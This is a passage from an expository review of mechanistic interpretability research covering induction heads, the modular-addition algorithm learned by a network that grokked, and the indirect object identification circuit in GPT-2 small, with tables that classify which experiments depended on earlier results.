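Removing most of the other heads seemed to improve in-context learning, which Olsson and colleagues admit "seems kind of crazy". Their explanation is that the damaged model is worse at predicting some tokens by other means, which leaves more room for in-context learning to improve its predictions. They report no experiment to test this, so this result does not add to the count of steps that depended on earlier results.

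Some induction heads also do more than copy. One head in the 40-layer model attended from a word in English, French or German to the matching place in an earlier version of the sentence in another of those languages. On random tokens, this head scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying, while a head that copied text literally scored 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying. Another head learned a pattern in made-up lines such as "January bird" and "April fish". It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type, even when a line of the wrong type shared a word.

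These examples make a broader role for induction heads plausible, but they come from a few hand-picked heads. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* suggests that induction heads may not all be alike. It distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from heads that carry the meaning of whole words, and tests the second kind on tasks that require the model to copy a meaning.

### What the first account missed

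The simple mechanism is only part of what induction heads do. In a comment published with the Olsson paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a replication in two-layer models. When his team forced a previous-token head to attend only to the previous token, the model kept 99% of that head's benefit. When they forced an induction head to follow the simple rule, the model kept only about 65% of that head's benefit. Letting the head match two tokens in a row, as in [A][B][C] … [A][B], recovered another 10%.

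Redwood then tested the mechanism more strictly in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. In causal scrubbing, researchers replace every part of the computation that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant with its value on another text. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should barely change. On texts where induction was likely to help, the intact two-layer model had a loss of 0.160, compared with 0.213 when the induction heads received a different text. Redwood scored each hypothesis by how far its loss fell from 0.213 toward 0.160.

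| What the hypothesis allows the induction heads to use | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| The current token for queries, the previous-token head for keys and the attended token for values | 35% |
| All first-layer heads, but only through their average attention to the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| The same, but with the last three tokens for queries and keys | 76% |
| The same, but with the previous-token head and three other first-layer heads running normally for queries and keys | 91% |
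| The 76% version, but treating those three other heads as if they always attended to the current token when they supply queries | 86% |

When Redwood tested the simple account's claims separately, the claim about queries closed only 51% of the gap, compared with 79% for keys and 90% for values. Nanda accordingly told AXRP that the original claim that composition involved only keys was "probably just wrong".

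The random-token test could not have revealed this. When a whole random sequence repeats, a head that matches one token and a head that matches several attend to the same place, so both pass. The Redwood researchers say the low scores did not surprise them much, and some of the Olsson paper's authors had guessed roughly the right figure beforehand. The experiments on the looser hypotheses were therefore hypothesis tests, not experiments prompted by surprise.

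Later work has also narrowed the claim about in-context learning. Many researchers use that term for few-shot learning, where a prompt gives several examples of a task and the model completes a new one. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head carries a summary of the task, so inserting its average output into a prompt with scrambled example answers helps the model answer correctly.

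In the first experiments, ablating induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy. But induction heads and function-vector heads overlap in behaviour, and when Yin and Steinhardt spared the strongest function-vector heads, ablating induction heads reduced accuracy no more than ablating random heads in models above a billion parameters. Ablating function-vector heads still reduced it a lot. In models above 345 million parameters, however, ablating induction heads affected the score based on the 50th and 500th tokens more than ablating function-vector heads did, though the difference shrank as the models grew.

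*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split in three more models. It also found that the harm from removing induction heads grew with position in the text, while the harm from removing function-vector heads soon levelled off. Olsson and colleagues said they were measuring the fall in loss, not few-shot learning, so these results mostly limit what others can conclude from their work. The two kinds of head may be more closely related than the split suggests, because Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads earlier in training.

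Induction heads still matter a great deal on some tasks. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all of them reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance on artificial sequences, while removing the same number of random heads had little effect. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse without them but stayed above chance.

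*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compares ablating a head with ablating an MLP, whereas Olsson and colleagues ablated only heads. In a 70-million-parameter model, ablating the strongest induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, and ablating the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. A large effect from ablating a head therefore doesn't show that the head is responsible for most of the behavior.

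### What each experiment waited for

Olsson and colleagues give six arguments for the link between induction heads and in-context learning, and two of them depend directly on the bump. One is that induction heads and in-context learning appear together during it. The other is the smeared-key argument, but only the part about timing depends on the bump, since the prediction for one-layer models follows from the mechanism alone. The ablations, the translation heads and the analysis of the mechanism could all have supported the link if nobody had seen a bump. The sixth argument, which extends the findings from small models to large ones, uses the bump as one of several similarities between them.

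Even without planning the argument, the team could have decided at the start to record the loss on every token and score every head throughout training, and the bump would have shown up in the same data.

The comparison of token losses before and after the bump is harder to classify. Nobody would have run it if the loss curve had been smooth, and the bump was probably unexpected. But neither paper records what Olah expected, so the comparison counts as targeted.

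In the table, the first seven experiments are from Elhage and colleagues and the rest are from Olsson and colleagues.

| Experiment | Class | Result it waited for |
|---|---|---|
| Read the weights of zero- and one-layer models | Planned | None |
| Use eigenvalues to test one-layer heads for copying | Hypothesis test | The largest weights mostly showed copying |
| Measure composition between all pairs of heads | Planned | None |
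| Look at the attention patterns of all heads in a two-layer model | Planned | None |
| Run the two-layer model on repeated random tokens | Hypothesis test | Some heads attended to earlier copies of the coming token |
| Check the eigenvalues of the induction heads' matching and copying matrices | Hypothesis test | Composition and attention patterns suggested a mechanism |
| Remove all routes through the values of two heads in a row | Planned | None, though the team used it to check an earlier result |
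| Record the loss during training | Planned | None |
| Compare token losses before and after the bump | Targeted, perhaps surprise-prompted | The bump |
| Measure in-context learning and score every head throughout training | Planned | None within this project, though the test for heads came from the earlier paper |
| Apply PCA to token losses throughout training | Planned | None |
| Compare large and small models' losses position by position | Surprise-prompted | The in-context learning score was nearly the same at every size |
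| Train models with smeared keys | Hypothesis test | In-context learning jumped only in models with more than one layer |
| Ablate every head in the small models | Planned | None |
| Compare the effects of ablation with the change across the bump | Targeted | The bump |
| Try individual induction heads on translation and pattern matching | Targeted | Probably the heads' scores on random tokens, but the order is not on record |

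## How was the modular-addition algorithm read out of a network that had grokked?

In 2022 researchers at OpenAI reported that small transformers trained on arithmetic and similar tasks could memorise their training examples long before they answered unseen ones correctly, a delay known as grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network was computing, then used that result to study how the network had learned the computation during training.

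The task was addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers between 0 and 112 and taking the remainder after dividing by 113. The network was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons, units that each compute one number. Its input was the three tokens a, b and "=", and it gave its answer at the "=". The team trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, using weight decay, which constantly pushes the weights towards zero.

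Training accuracy soon reached 100%, while accuracy on the unseen pairs stayed low until about epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%. Before that rise, the network did worse than random guessing on unseen pairs. Nanda explained on AXRP that a sensible guesser would spread its probability evenly over all 113 answers, but training doesn't teach a network to do this when it already gets every training example right.

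### Addition as rotation

Modular addition works like a clock. Place the numbers 0 to 112 at equal distances around a circle, and adding b to a means turning a further b steps. Going past the top takes off 113 automatically. The network does this at several frequencies. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113, so at frequency 14 each number is 14 places further round than the one before it. The algorithm has four steps:

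1. The embedding, which turns each token into a vector, represents a by cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa), and b by cos(wₖb) and sin(wₖb). This is easy, because the embedding is a lookup table and needs only 113 values of each wave.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
   cos(wₖ(a+b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb)
   sin(wₖ(a+b)) = sin(wₖa)cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa)sin(wₖb)
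   This is the hard step, because the network has to multiply one input by the other.
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights turn the result back by the angle of c:
   cos(wₖ(a+b−c)) = cos(wₖ(a+b))cos(wₖc) + sin(wₖ(a+b))sin(wₖc)
   The values for c are fixed numbers stored in the weights, so this is only a weighted sum. It reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
4. The network adds up these cosines over its frequencies to get the logit of c.

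For example, 100 + 30 = 130, which is 17 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the angle for 100 is 140.2° and the angle for 30 is 258.1°. They add up to 398.2°, which is equivalent to 38.2°, the angle for 17. The cosine of the difference between this angle and a candidate answer's angle is 1 for 17 and 0.71 for 18.

With only one frequency, however, some wrong answers come very close. Eight steps of 14 make 112, one place short of a full circle, so the answer 25 scores 0.998. Adding more frequencies solves this, because a wrong answer that is close to the right one at one frequency is usually far from it at another. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52:

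| Frequency | Answer 17 (correct) | Answer 18 | Answer 25 | Answer 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Sum | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

The answers 1 and 33 tie for second, each scoring about half as much as 17. The table weights all five frequencies equally, whereas the real network has a separate weight for each.

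### From circles to a Fourier transform

According to the paper's contribution statement, Tom Lieberum set up the simplified network early in the project and found the "surprising periodicity" inside it. Nanda then worked out the algorithm. In the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda (2024) described the clues that led him to it. Other researchers had already published two-dimensional plots of such networks' embeddings, in which the numbers lay in circles. Heat maps of each neuron's activation for every pair (a, b) also showed patterns that repeated at regular intervals.

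The repetition suggested trying a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves of different frequencies. There are 56 possible frequencies here, since k and 113 − k give the same waves. Only six were strong in the embedding. In an untrained network, whose weights are random, all 56 would have been about equally strong.

Knowing the frequencies did not reveal what the network did with them. Nanda told AXRP that he stared at the weights for a week and a half before he understood the algorithm, then spent another week or two refining the account. He said the algorithm seems natural to him now but was "emphatically not obvious in foresight". He also mentioned a DeepMind researcher who had come up with it independently, and concluded that finding it did not take a unique flash of inspiration.

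These two remarks are compatible, because several people may reach the same algorithm by studying the problem even if none of them could have named it at the start. Nanda does not say whether the other researcher had looked inside a trained network first, which matters for judging whether experiments planned in advance would have included a Fourier transform.

### Four lines of evidence

Nanda and colleagues give four kinds of evidence that the network uses this algorithm, the first of which is periodicity. One attention head's weights repeated with frequency 35 and one neuron's activations with frequency 42. The Fourier transform of the logits had only 20 sizeable components, all from the five frequencies in the table above. The sixth frequency in the embedding seems to go unused. These patterns show that the network works with waves, but they don't show that it uses them to add angles.

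The weights are more informative. Almost everything that affects the logits passes through the MLP, so the logits are close to a single matrix multiplied by the neurons' activations. If the network uses the proposed algorithm, this matrix should contain only ten directions, the cosine and sine of wₖc for each of the five frequencies. Removing them left less than 0.55% of the matrix's overall size.

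The team then measured the neurons' activations along each of the ten directions. The algorithm predicts cos(wₖ(a+b)) or sin(wₖ(a+b)) along each one, and these functions explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance. The two products in each identity should also have coefficients of equal magnitude. For the cosine at frequency 14, the measured coefficients were 44.6 and −43.6. This close match is hard to explain unless the network is adding angles, because merely using periodic signals would not require it.

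Individual neurons also fit the account. For 433 of the 512, a formula using waves of a single frequency and their products explained more than 85% of the variance. When the team grouped these neurons by frequency, each group affected the logits only through its own frequency. The network therefore runs five versions of the calculation in parallel, one for each frequency, and adds the results.

Finally, the team replaced or removed parts of the computation and measured the loss:

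| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cos(wₖ(a+b)) and sin(wₖ(a+b)) parts of the neurons | 0.55 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the logits with a weighted sum of the five cosines | 0.47 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove all other frequencies from the logits | 0.72 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
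| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network did worse than assigning equal probability to all 113 answers, which gives a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits also raised the loss considerably. Several of the other changes improved the network's performance, probably because they removed remnants of what it had memorised.

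Unlike in ordinary ablations, the experimenter in a Fourier ablation removes a frequency from the logits by running the network on all 12,769 pairs, collecting the outputs in one table and editing the table as a whole. Nanda conceded on AXRP that this is "a kind of weird thing to do" and that people could reasonably object to it. The evidence from the output weights does not depend on this procedure.

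### Following the algorithm through training

Once the team knew the key frequencies, they could test when the network had begun to use them. They defined two measures and applied them to copies of the network saved during training. For restricted loss, they kept only the parts of the logits that the algorithm would produce, to measure how well the network would do with the algorithm alone. For excluded loss, they removed only the key frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing a few should do much less harm to a network that has memorised the answers than to one that uses the algorithm.

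During the first 1,400 epochs, training loss and excluded loss fell together while restricted loss stayed high, as the network memorised the training pairs. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, training and test loss hardly moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The rise in excluded loss means that the network was relying more and more on the key frequencies, even for pairs it had already memorised. Nanda and colleagues call this phase circuit formation.

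In the cleanup phase, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the weights shrank sharply, test loss suddenly dropped, and Chan's measure of how concentrated the weights were in a few frequencies rose steeply. The sudden improvement therefore came after the network had largely built the algorithm, as it removed the memorised answers that had been masking it. This counts against an earlier suggestion that a grokking network moves randomly among solutions that fit the training data until it reaches one that generalises.

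The last two phases are not cleanly separated, because restricted loss kept falling during cleanup. The paper does not explain why cleanup is so abrupt. Nanda offered several guesses on AXRP, including a feedback loop in which losing some of the memorisation makes the rest less useful. The role of weight decay is better established. The networks took longer to grok with less weight decay, and did not grok at all without it or some similar pressure. The delay also depended on the amount of data, and with enough of it, training and test loss fell together.

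Nobody could have computed restricted or excluded loss for this network before finding its key frequencies, because these differ from one training run to the next. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Nanda, lists the key frequencies for four networks trained on the same modulus from different random starts. One network used 16, 30 and 56, another used 11, 12 and 18, and the other two used four frequencies each.

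Nanda told AXRP that the two measures had a major weakness if the aim is to predict sudden changes, because they required the finished circuit first. Another was that they gave no threshold at which grokking should begin. He had also tried forecasting from a PCA of the logits. He recalled that at epoch 8,000 he predicted grokking at about epoch 11,000, and that it happened at about 10,500. But this worked only when he calculated the principal components from the whole training run, including the part he was trying to predict.

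Later work partly explains where the frequencies come from. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler network without attention, mostly with a modulus of 23. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies, which compete during training. The frequency that wins is generally one that starts strong and whose input and output waves are already nearly aligned. Nanda had seen a hint of this in his own network, where a direction that ended up representing one wave was already somewhat aligned with it before training.

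He and colleagues also divide grokking into three stages, but theirs do not exactly match the earlier ones. In their network, test loss fell steeply while the weights were still growing, and weight decay dominated only in the last stage, whereas the weights in Nanda and colleagues' network were already shrinking during circuit formation. The two teams used different networks, moduli and amounts of training data, so the exact sequence of phases probably depends on the set-up.

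### The Clock and the Pizza

The same task can have more than one solution. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the algorithm described above the Clock and compared two networks trained on addition modulo 59. One was an ordinary one-layer transformer. In the other, they fixed the attention weights to always give both inputs equal weight. With fixed weights, the attention heads cannot multiply one input by the other, a step the Clock needs.

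The second network also placed the numbers on circles, but it used what the team call the Pizza algorithm. Instead of adding the two angles, it takes the point halfway between the two numbers:

½[(cos wₖa, sin wₖa) + (cos wₖb, sin wₖb)] = cos(wₖ(a−b)/2) · (cos(wₖ(a+b)/2), sin(wₖ(a+b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. This needs only absolute values, which an MLP can compute easily. The resulting logit is |cos(wₖ(a−b)/2)| cos(wₖ(a+b−c)), which is the Clock's logit multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between a and b. When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, so the lines are hard to tell apart.

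For 100 + 30 at frequency 14, the extra factor is 0.52, so that frequency would contribute about half as much as it does in the Clock. Other frequencies place the two numbers differently and can make up for the loss. When Zhong and colleagues cut the Pizza network down to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, while the ordinary transformer got 100%.

Two tests distinguished the algorithms. The first measures whether small changes to a and to b affect the logits in the same way, as they should in the Pizza but not generally in the Clock. The Pizza network scored 99.37% and the ordinary network 33.36%. The second measures how little the correct answer's logit depends on the distance between a and b, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Pizza network scored 0.17 and the ordinary network 0.85. With one circle in the Pizza network isolated, the Pizza formula explained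 about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. They studied all the neurons of one frequency together instead of one at a time. In both types of network, including two networks that Zhong's team had published, PCA of the neurons' inputs gave a flat disc, the shape expected from the Pizza. Across hundreds of trained networks, the two types were almost indistinguishable by this kind of comparison. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

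This puts the second step of the original account in doubt, because the network may not multiply the inputs as the Clock requires. The other steps are less affected, since both algorithms use the circles, the few key frequencies and the final comparison of angles. Some evidence also suggests that the original network did not use the Pizza algorithm alone. Five cosines without the distance factor explained 95% of the variance in its logits, but they would have explained only about 81% (8/π², averaging over all pairs and answers) if the logits had followed the Pizza formula exactly.

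*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares the algorithm that the two versions share to the Chinese remainder theorem, which finds a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Since 113 is prime, a network cannot split the problem into smaller remainders like this. But a neuron at one frequency can respond to a set of numbers that lie close together on its circle, and neurons at other frequencies can narrow the choice until one answer stands out.

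On this account, the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Networks with a trainable embedding or more than one hidden layer do use few frequencies, as the original network did. Networks with a single hidden layer and no embedding tend to use every available frequency. The ones that He and colleagues trained with a modulus of 23 used all 11.

### The dispute over permutations

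Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a well-behaved rule for combining any two. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* extended the addition algorithm to groups in general. Each element gets a matrix instead of a rotation, and the network combines two elements by multiplying their matrices.

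In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the same set-up for rearrangements of five and six objects and came to a different conclusion. They found that the networks sort rearrangements into cosets, which are equal-sized blocks that divide up the group. For example, one coset contains every rearrangement that puts object 5 in first place. Some neurons fire only when the combined result does not put a given object in a given place. With five objects and five places, there are 25 such facts, which together identify the result.

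Stander and colleagues' discovery also began with looking at the network. They report that they saw no clear structure until they plotted the neurons' values before the MLP sets negative values to zero. One neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values, which matched the cosets of a subgroup of 20 rearrangements. They then found the same kind of pattern in nearly every neuron.

The results in *A Toy Model of Universality* left room for disagreement about the matrix account. The account explained between 95% and 98% of the variance in the logits of the four networks trained on addition modulo 113. For one network trained on rearrangements of five objects, it explained over 99% of the variance in the embedding but only 59% of the variance in the logits. Both teams studied tiny networks with a fully understood task, and Stander and colleagues take the disagreement as a warning about how hard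 it is to be confident in this kind of analysis.

The two descriptions may be compatible. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) credits a 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues with reconciling them. Jeong, Kim and Hwang calculate, from the task alone, which part of the embedding space a network will use. For modular addition, the calculation gives the familiar cosine and sine waves. It can't predict which frequencies a network will use when the modulus is prime, because any one of them is enough to tell all the numbers apart.

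Jeong and colleagues tested the prediction by training a network on rearrangements of five objects, with its embeddings confined to the calculated space from the start. The median time to grokking fell from 64,050 training steps to 150. This is strong evidence that finding the right representation takes up most of the delay on that task.

### Which steps depended on earlier results

Grokking was a surprise, but other researchers had already published it, so training a network that groks counts as planned. The Fourier transform of the embedding is harder to classify. The published circles might have been enough to suggest it, but in Nanda's account the periodic heat maps helped to prompt it, so it counts as a hypothesis test. Nanda and colleagues call the periodicity surprising, but there is no record of what they had expected to see instead. They also call it surprising that test accuracy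 jumped only during cleanup, but they report no experiment that they ran because of it. The table therefore contains no confirmed case of an experiment prompted by a surprise, and one possible case, the Fourier transform.

| Experiment | Class | Result it waited for |
|---|---|---|
| Train small transformers until they grok | Planned | None within this project, though it followed from the published discovery of grokking |
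| Draw heat maps of attention and neuron activations over all pairs | Planned | None |
| Apply a Fourier transform to the embedding | Hypothesis test, perhaps surprise-prompted | The heat maps and the published plots looked periodic |
| Apply a Fourier transform to the logits and the output weights | Hypothesis test | The embedding contained only a few frequencies |
| Measure the neurons' activations along the ten directions | Hypothesis test | The output weights contained only ten important directions |
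| Fit each neuron with waves of one frequency | Hypothesis test | Neuron activations were periodic |
| Replace parts of the network with the algorithm's formulas | Hypothesis test | The weights and activations suggested the algorithm |
| Remove frequencies from the logits | Hypothesis test | Five frequencies dominated the logits |
| Measure restricted and excluded loss throughout training | Targeted | The five key frequencies of the finished network |
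| Measure how concentrated the weights are in a few frequencies throughout training | Targeted | The finished network's weights used few frequencies |
| Record the size of the weights throughout training | Planned | None |
| Vary the weight decay and the amount of training data | Planned | None |

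## How was the indirect object identification circuit traced in GPT-2 small?

Unlike the modular addition network, which had a single task, GPT-2 small learned many behaviours by predicting web text, so Wang and colleagues had to choose one to study. Their main example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject.

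"Interpretability in the Wild" tested GPT-2 small on sentences made by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one (e^3.56 ≈ 35). The right name's probability averaged only 49%. The analysis therefore explains how the model chooses between the two names, but not why it predicts a name at all.

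A person could do the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and giving the one left. The circuit does much the same with 26 attention heads. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with both counted from zero.

| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
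| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At the token after the first "John", record that "John" came before it |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first and record the position |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from the first |
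| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly raise the logit of "Mary" when the name movers are switched off |

The team found these heads in almost the opposite order, starting at the output and working backwards.

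### From the output to the name movers

Early in the project, the team knocked out each MLP in turn. Only the first mattered much, and without it the logit difference changed sign. The team then let the MLPs run normally and concentrated on attention heads, the only components that can move a name from one position to another. The resulting account doesn't explain what the later MLPs contribute. Each seems to matter little alone, but knocking out all the MLPs after the first together lowered the logit difference to −1.1.

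To find the heads that act directly on the output, the team path-patched every head. They replaced each head's output at the token "to" with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the direct route to the logits. Replacing 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference, while replacing 10.7 or 11.10 greatly increased it. The team could have specified this sweep before seeing any results, but every later step in the chain depended on the five heads they found with it.

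On average, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 put 59% of their attention on the right name, which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. The team first tested this on 500 sentences. The more attention a head gave a name, the more strongly its output pointed towards that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. This pattern could have been specific to those sentences, so the team also tested the heads' weights.

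For the weight test, the team took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP and multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices, as if the head attended only to that position, then converted the result into logits. The copy score is the share of 1,000 cases in which the name was among the top five tokens. All three heads scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head, so the team called them name movers.

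The same test, with the sign of the head's output reversed, gave 98% for heads 10.7 and 11.10, compared with 12% for an average head. These negative name movers attend to names in the same way as the name movers but lower those names' logits. Wang and colleagues suggested that they might hedge against confident mistakes, but did not investigate further.

### What directs the name movers' attention

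The name movers copy what they attend to, so the next question was why they attend to "Mary" and not to "John". An earlier head could influence them through their values, keys or queries. The copy scores had already explained the values. The key at "Mary" can't depend on which name is repeated, because information only moves forwards and the repetition comes after "Mary". That left the queries, which the name movers compute at "to".

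The team therefore ran a second sweep, patching the route from every earlier head to the name movers' queries. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 stood out. When the team patched all four at once, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The researchers ruled out the keys by argument alone. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) later checked this with a different method on 100 prompts. Among all the inputs to the name movers, the S-inhibition heads ranked first for queries and only tenth for keys, which supports their conclusion.

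The S-inhibition heads put about half their attention (0.51) on the second "John", yet they make the name movers attend less to the first "John". The team suspected that the S-inhibition heads pass on both which name occurs twice (the token signal) and where it first occurred (the position signal). Both signals point to the same name in ordinary sentences, so the team built sentences that separated the two signals.

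In the table below, the input is always "Mary and John … John", and the logit difference is always Mary's logit minus John's. Only the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads come from another sentence. Anna and Paul stand for random names.

| Source of the S-inhibition outputs | Token signal | Position signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | Original | Original | 3.55 |
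| Anna and Paul … Paul | Unrelated | Original | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … Mary | Reversed | Original | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John | Original | Reversed | −0.99 |
| Paul and Anna … Paul | Unrelated | Reversed | −1.96 |
| Mary and John … Mary | Reversed | Reversed | −3.16 |

With both signals reversed, the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary". The six results fit a simple sum,

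logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or reversed token signal. The average error is about 7% of the normal logit difference. Position therefore has more than twice the effect of the name itself.

The result barely changed (3.57 against 3.56) when the outputs came from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the two uses of the subject's name. This suggests that the position signal encodes how far back the first use is. The paper leaves open how the model computes and stores that distance.

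### How the model detects the repeated name

To find where the position signal came from, the team patched routes from earlier heads to the S-inhibition heads' queries, keys and values. Patching routes into the queries had no significant effect, and patching routes into the values had the largest effect. Four heads had a large effect through the values. At the second "John", heads 0.1 and 3.0 attended to the first "John", while heads 5.5 and 6.9 attended to the token after it, as induction heads do.

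An induction head needs a previous-token head to shape its keys, so if heads 5.5 and 6.9 were induction heads, previous-token heads should affect their keys. The team patched paths to those keys at the token after the first "John" and found heads 2.2 and 4.11, which both attend mainly to the previous token. They also patched paths to the queries, because Olsson and colleagues had described a version of induction in GPT-2 that works through queries, but found no significant effect.

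Patching routes to the S-inhibition heads' keys revealed three more heads. Heads 5.8 and 5.9 attend to the token after the first "John", and head 0.10 attends to the first "John". All three spread their attention more widely, though. The team guessed that these heads strengthen the position signal.

To see whether these heads behave the same way outside the task, the team ran the model on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again, and scored every head:

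- 2.2 and 4.11 had the two highest scores in the whole model for attending to the previous token.
- 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the current token.
- 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for attending to the token after an earlier copy, and among the 20 heads that contributed most to predicting the next token.

Head 0.10 did not stand out in the test on random tokens because its behaviour is too specialised. On ordinary text, it mostly attends to the current token, but when that token is a repeated name, it attends to the earlier occurrence.

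Finally, the team checked that the duplicate-token and induction heads supply the position signal. They replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences where the repeated name first occurred in the other place. This produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference caused by patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Using outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. The duplicate-token and induction heads therefore pass on the position and hardly any information about the name, which the S-inhibition heads could read directly at the second "John".

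Induction heads normally help to predict the token that followed last time, which here would be "went". In this circuit, later heads use their output as a position signal. Wang and colleagues call this use unexpected, but they tested the position signal because the heads' attention depends on where the first "John" is, so the test would have made sense without any surprise. The evidence for this part of the circuit is weaker than for the name movers, because the team did not examine the heads' weights.

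### The knockout that hardly mattered

Most classes contained several heads that did nearly the same thing, so the team checked whether they had missed any by knocking out all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads contribute most of the direct push towards "Mary".

Surprisingly, the logit difference had not collapsed when the team switched off the name movers, so they repeated the first sweep with those heads still off. Several heads that had contributed little before now pushed strongly towards the right name. The negative name movers pushed against it less, and one of them, head 10.7, began to raise its logit.

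Of the heads that now mattered, eight affected the logit difference by more than 2% and belonged to no other class. The team named these backup name movers. Only four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) closely resemble ordinary name movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends more to the first "John" and copies that, and 9.7 attends to the second "John" and pushes its logit down. The team call the 2% cut-off arbitrary and say the exact choice of backup heads makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour.

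Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the effect of the knockout again and also found a small change. The logit difference fell by 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

They also showed why a sweep of the intact model can miss such heads. Suppose one head never does anything, while another would contribute only if the name movers failed. Ablating either head in the intact model has no effect, and their activations and gradients can also be identical. Distinguishing them requires an experiment on a model whose name movers have been disabled.

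In practice, the backups are weakly detectable in the intact model. Gong and colleagues ranked all the other heads by how likely they were to be backups, and scored each ranking on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665, while comparing each head's effect before and after removing the name movers scored 0.941.

The choice of heads to remove first also mattered. When the team instead removed other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal caused, the score fell to about 0.40. A battery of experiments would therefore have had to include this particular trio out of all possible trios. The team knew which heads to remove because the first sweep had identified them.

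### The averages that kept the clue

Knocking out the duplicate-token and induction heads seemed to do little, even though the proposed circuit relied on them to detect the repeated name. This was another surprise, and it exposed a mistake in the team's mean ablations, which had first used averages over sentences of the same kind as those being tested.

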